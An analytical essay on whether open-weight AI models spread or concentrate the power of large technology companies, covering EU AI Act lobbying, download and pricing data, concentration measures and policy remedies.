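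OpenAI has both shared and withheld its work. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its staff to publish their work and promised to share any patents. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model, saying people could misuse it. Researchers at Brown University published a replica that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. By then it had set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their stake, and had announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, data and training method secret, citing competition as well as safety.

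Widder and colleagues question whether rented models are safer. One reply is that a seller can monitor customers and cut off those who misuse a model, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights. This reply does not address secrecy for competitive reasons, which OpenAI admitted. In August 2025 OpenAI released weights again, this time for its gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but kept its flagship models closed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the full weights of Kimi K3 in 2026 under its own licence. Users depend on the terms each company chooses, and releasing one model under a permissive licence does not commit a company to doing so again.

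### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

While the European Parliament was considering the AI Act, LAION, a nonprofit that publishes training data, led an open letter warning that the rules would stifle open-source AI. It objected to requirements such as risk assessments for high-risk uses and documentation of how systems work. According to Widder and colleagues, companies lobbied harder. Google predicted "a chilling effect on open collaboration", and the head of GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, argued that the Act should not apply to open-source AI. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Cisco, IBM and Oracle, said compliance would discourage open-source development in Europe.

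In May 2023, OpenAI argued for stricter rules, but only for future models. Sam Altman proposed to Congress that the government license powerful AI systems, while OpenAI opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for less capable models, including open-source ones and its own GPT-4. Widder and colleagues see this as protecting the market leader, because the rules would burden anyone trying to overtake it. OpenAI would also have needed a licence for its own next models, but a rich company can afford that more easily than a newcomer.

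Widder and colleagues argue that Microsoft gained from both open-source software and calls to license AI, because it owned GitHub and had invested heavily in OpenAI. GitHub benefits when people write open-source code freely, and Microsoft used such code to train its programming assistant, Copilot. Licensing could shield OpenAI from challengers, and talk of dangerous models advertises how powerful they are. But the two positions hardly conflict, since OpenAI's licensing proposal exempted open models below its threshold. And if Microsoft gains under either policy, a legislator cannot use the company's interest to judge which policy is better.

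The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 exempts less than the lobbyists wanted. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots. Article 53 frees developers of open general-purpose models from having to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

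Article 53's exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times as many. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude models whose licences set user thresholds, as Llama's does. The exemption is therefore of little use to Meta, whose claim to openness Widder and colleagues criticise most.

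The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models may shift costs onto small companies. Widder and colleagues cite the computer scientist Zeerak Talat, who warned that exempting a base model would leave the legal requirements to the firm that fine-tunes it. The final text partly addresses this. A start-up that builds a high-risk medical system on an exempt model must document its system fully, but Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information the maker needs. Open-source components are excepted from this requirement unless they are general-purpose models.

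If a company would gain from an exemption, legislators have a reason to check its arguments, but those arguments may still be right. Organisations with less to gain made similar ones. In July 2023 EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons and the digital policy group Open Future joined GitHub and Hugging Face in asking the EU for rules better suited to open-source development. EleutherAI, the maker of Pythia, gives its models away, although it is not wholly independent of business. Hugging Face and another AI company, Stability AI, have funded both it and LAION.

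LAION said open models are safer because outsiders can audit them. Widder and colleagues reply that an audit needs much the same documentation as the draft Act required. This is a good answer for a project like Pythia, which publishes its documentation anyway. It is less convincing for risk assessments, because a volunteer group may have nobody to do them and no money to hire someone.

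## Whether openness spreads power: replies and measurements

Widder, West and Whittaker conclude that openness alone will not spread power over AI. They also make the stronger claim that 'open' AI "could serve to further concentrate, rather than challenge, Big Tech power" if governments leave the large companies unchecked and let them shape the rules on open source.

Evidence about the present market can test the weaker claim, which is true if open models are plentiful and a few companies still have most of the power. Testing the stronger claim requires a comparison with a world in which developers kept their models closed and everything else stayed the same. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the *Nature* article states that its authors analysed no dataset. Without the comparison, the conditions themselves might explain the harm. If legislators exempt large companies from regulation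 and neglect antitrust law, those companies may grow stronger whether or not anyone publishes weights, and openness would be to blame only if it made the exemptions easier to win.

### Monoculture and small firms

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan considered the effects of having fewer open models when they argued in 2023 against Sam Altman's proposal to license AI developers. They warned that if only a few companies could get a licence, decisions across the economy would rely on the same few models and repeat the same mistakes. They called this a monoculture. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model might then be rejected everywhere. They expected open models to preserve some variety.

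Widder and colleagues reply that the monoculture already exists, because a few companies dominate both the industry and academic research. They add that relying on a handful of popular open models would create an equally dangerous single point of failure. As evidence they cite *BadNets*, in which researchers trained a hidden fault into an image-recognition model and found that the fault could survive retraining for a new task. Both points are sound, but neither rules out that licensing would make the problem worse. A company with a copy of the weights can also test and retrain its model, which allows variety that customers of a closed model may not have.

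In its open letter on the EU's AI Act, LAION also argued that small businesses could enter the market by fine-tuning existing models instead of buying access to a large company's. Widder and colleagues reply that these businesses still run their products on the large companies' infrastructure "as a rule", and have to accept the design of the base model. The point about infrastructure is weaker now, because specialised companies such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras compete to host open-weight models, and programs like llama.cpp let some businesses run the models on their own machines.

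The second part is still broadly right, though fine-tuning can reverse some of a developer's decisions. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

Zeerak Talat argued against LAION that exempting base models would leave small firms with the cost of complying with the law. How much this matters depends on what a developer must publish to earn the exemption. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat the legal definition of open source as an incentive and ask which standard would lead developers to make good choices. A lax definition could leave a small firm with the paperwork but without the information needed to complete it, which a strict definition would at least require the developer to publish.

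### Critics who share the diagnosis

Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future, a European digital policy group, accept most of the critique. In Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), they write that openness can both challenge and enable concentrated power. But they insist that any alternative to Big Tech's AI must still be open. Widder, West and Whittaker also consider maximal openness necessary, so the difference is one of emphasis. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), which followed a discussion with the three, again agreed with the critique and argued for keeping openness.

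In *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, published two months before the 2023 paper, policy consultants Derek Slater and Betsy Masiello (2023) answered that it depends. Slater had earlier spent 15 years in Google's public policy team. The two pointed to Firefox, an open-source browser that gave people another choice and pushed the market forward, although a few companies still dominate browsers.

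Much of Slater and Masiello's argument depends on whether smaller developers can make models that are good enough for most purposes. A shop that wants to sort customers' emails can choose the cheapest model once several are accurate enough. A bank looking for flaws in its software before criminals find them may want the best model available, whatever it costs. Large companies keep more of their advantage in markets where customers want the best model.

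Widder and colleagues discuss this essay in their paper, accepting that open models drive innovation but objecting that such innovation does not change who uses AI and who is subjected to it. If an employer screens applicants with a fine-tuned Llama model, the employer has gained a choice of suppliers, but the applicants have no more say than before. Market statistics do not measure this kind of power, so the measurements below test only part of the critique.

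### What people download

The fullest record of open-model use comes from Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the platform's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, and the team had access to internal records.

Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Because software keeps automatically fetching old models that nobody is really using, for most comparisons they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Paid annotators recorded further details, such as the availability of training data, for 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads.

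Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of model downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and the share of developers outside the top 20 had grown from about 20% to more than half. The change began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator from outside the three companies, which thousands of hobbyists adapted to particular artistic styles. Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of its base model, but they traced base models only for the most popular models. Some of the apparent growth among small developers may therefore come from models adapted from those of large companies.

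The three companies' decline also reflects what they chose to publish. OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest models, and Hugging Face's records don't include the customers who pay for it. A company that stopped publishing weights could therefore disappear from these figures while becoming more powerful.

Even among open models, downloads are only a rough measure of use, because a download for a hobbyist's abandoned experiment counts as much as one by a company that then serves the model to a million people. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the data for broad trends rather than exact shares. Most downloads are also of small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, while leading chatbots run on models hundreds of times larger.

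Downloads had been spreading across more developers, but this partly reversed in 2025. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of downloads. Chinese developers had 17.1% in total, slightly more than American developers with 15.8%. The largest share for a single uploader, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. These figures count downloads by uploader, so models made by Chinese developers may account for more than 17.1%.

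Models whose training data was disclosed and available made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% by 2025. More developers have a share of the market than in 2022, but the typical download has less of the transparency that Widder, West and Whittaker value in systems like Pythia.

### How to measure concentration

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring each company's market share and adding the results:

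HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 1, and a market with many tiny companies scores close to 0. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated (1,800 on the scale they use).

The result depends on which market one measures. Suppose that ten developers each have 10% of the market for open models, and that all of them rent computing power from three cloud companies with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%:

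- developers: 10 × 0.10² = 0.10
- clouds: 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

Competition among model developers can be healthy even as ownership of the chips they rely on becomes more concentrated. Stable Diffusion's developers ended the large companies' dominance of model downloads, but they trained the model on Amazon's cloud. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners of AI chips increased their share of the world's AI compute in 2024 and 2025, while open models multiplied.

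This growth supports the weaker claim but cannot establish the stronger one, since the five companies might have gained just as much if every model had been closed. The index also doesn't measure how easily customers can switch clouds. A developer who has a model's weights can move them to another provider if the current one raises prices, while someone who rents a closed model can move only to a cloud that the model's owner has approved.

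### Price and use

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared open and closed models directly. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens on average, although they cost about six times as much. If an open model costs one unit per token, the closed models' share of spending is:

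(0.80 × 6) ÷ (0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × 1) = 96%

This fits the share of more than 95% that Nagle and Yue found. The performance gap was much smaller than the price gap. New closed models led by about 10% on standard tests, and open ones usually caught up within three to six months.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers chose a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and better on those tests. They estimated that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The estimate is uncertain, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of that market and other methods of scaling up gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The data also exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines. Customers may have had good reasons for their choice that the tests did not measure, or they may have found switching too much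 trouble. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations.

Their findings support both sides of the argument. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition between them keeps its price close to the cost of computing, so openness clearly benefits customers. But if most customers stay with closed models anyway, a cheap and capable alternative is not enough to shift the market.

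Customers have since moved toward open models, at least on OpenRouter. By mid-2026, open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens from models that the venture capitalist Tunguz could classify as open or closed (*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). But if closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would receive about 73% of the spending with only 30.9% of the tokens. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare and switch models, so its figures are a poor guide to which models a hospital or bank with a long contract would use.

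The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in June 2026, according to Epoch AI data in AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. That delay hardly matters for Slater and Masiello's shop, but the real gap may be wider for harder work. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that public tests miss many of the closed models' recent improvements. He expects a small group of leading developers to form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, but he also predicts that open models will create more value overall, with the revenue spread across many companies. If he is right, the weaker claim will hold at the top of the market, but the stronger one will look doubtful elsewhere.

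### Chinese models and the location of power

Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models, which could mean that power has spread or only that it has moved. The concentration index alone cannot show which. If three companies each hold a third of the market and three others of the same size replace them, the index stays at 0.33. If the newcomers join the old companies and all six have equal shares, it falls to 0.17. Among open models, 2025 looked more like the first case, as downloads became concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen. The market for open and closed models together is closer to the second, because American companies are still strong and customers have more suppliers than they did in 2022.

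Of the Chinese companies, Alibaba is already a technology giant with a large cloud business, so the success of its Qwen models partly replaces one kind of Big Tech with another. DeepSeek, however, was a newcomer. According to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, it was not one of the Chinese government's chosen national champions, and it learned from open models that others had published. This is some of the best evidence against the stronger claim, since openness helped a company outside the established group catch up.

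Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* gives two reasons to doubt that such companies are fully independent. They may have trained their models partly on the output of closed ones (distillation), in which case American companies paid for much of the exploration. They may also receive state support that outsiders cannot see.

*Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter West co-wrote for an AI Now Institute report, responds to DeepSeek. It argues that efficient models do not necessarily weaken the large companies, because the most advanced work still takes enormous amounts of compute and cheaper AI encourages more use. Microsoft can earn money from that use through its cloud, whoever made the model. This is plausible, but if both expensive and cheap models strengthen cloud companies, it is hard to see what kind of model would count against the argument. A better test is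 who serves the extra demand, and the answer could change if independent hosts and personal machines take a larger share.

In an interview for the AI Now Institute in early 2026, Whittaker described the United States and China as two poles of power in AI and said other countries embrace open models out of a justified anxiety about their independence. She thinks these models can be useful, for instance to a business that must keep its data on its own premises, but do not challenge the concentration of infrastructure, data and distribution. Signal itself uses a small open-source model to find and blur faces in photographs without sending the photographs anywhere.

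Her account may understate how much a downloaded copy helps such countries. If a Brazilian hospital runs Qwen on its own computers, it sends Alibaba neither money nor patients' records, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. The hospital still depends on Alibaba for the next version, as developers who had built on Llama discovered when Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

### Remedies

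The *Nature* article treats antitrust enforcement and data privacy protections as necessary alongside openness. A competition authority can block a takeover or stop a cloud company from favouring its own models, and a privacy law can limit how much personal data large platforms collect that smaller rivals cannot. These measures restrain existing power but do not supply newcomers with chips. Privacy law can also strengthen large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018, websites dropped many of their outside technology suppliers but tended to keep the largest, which made that market more concentrated.

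In 2023, Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland proposed exempting "open source and open access" developers from antitrust scrutiny so that they could share costs, knowledge and marketing networks. Widder and colleagues object that "open access" would include any model that a company rents out online, and so nearly the whole market. A narrower exemption for small developers who pool money for a training run would avoid this objection and address the cost that keeps most of them out.

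Warso and Keller of Open Future want the EU to provide the missing resources by investing in public computing power for open-source AI and supporting data commons, which are shared collections with rules that protect contributors. Such rules might suit a group like Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, better than fully open data would. BLOOM, the main precedent for public compute, involved more than 1,000 researchers, 117 days of training and a computing grant worth about €3 million. But its makers did not intend it for commercial-scale deployment, and a public supercomputer does not by itself bring a model to customers.

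Large companies have made their own case for openness. On 24 July 2026, a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among clouds, chip makers and applications as well as among model developers, and that closed models alone would leave "critical technology in the hands of a few providers". They also defend distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison, it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

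Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed the letter, so four of the five largest owners of AI compute were warning about concentration. None of the signatories promised to publish weights or training data, and the letter contains no call for antitrust enforcement or privacy law. This fits the pattern of lobbying that Widder, West and Whittaker described in 2023, although EleutherAI and Mozilla also signed.

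Two of the coalition's requests resemble Open Future's: more access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and tools. The signatories do not specify who should own the computers. A government could build public machines, as Warso and Keller want, or pay for start-ups to use Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Either policy would let more people train models, but the second would also send public money to the companies whose power Widder, West and Whittaker want to reduce.
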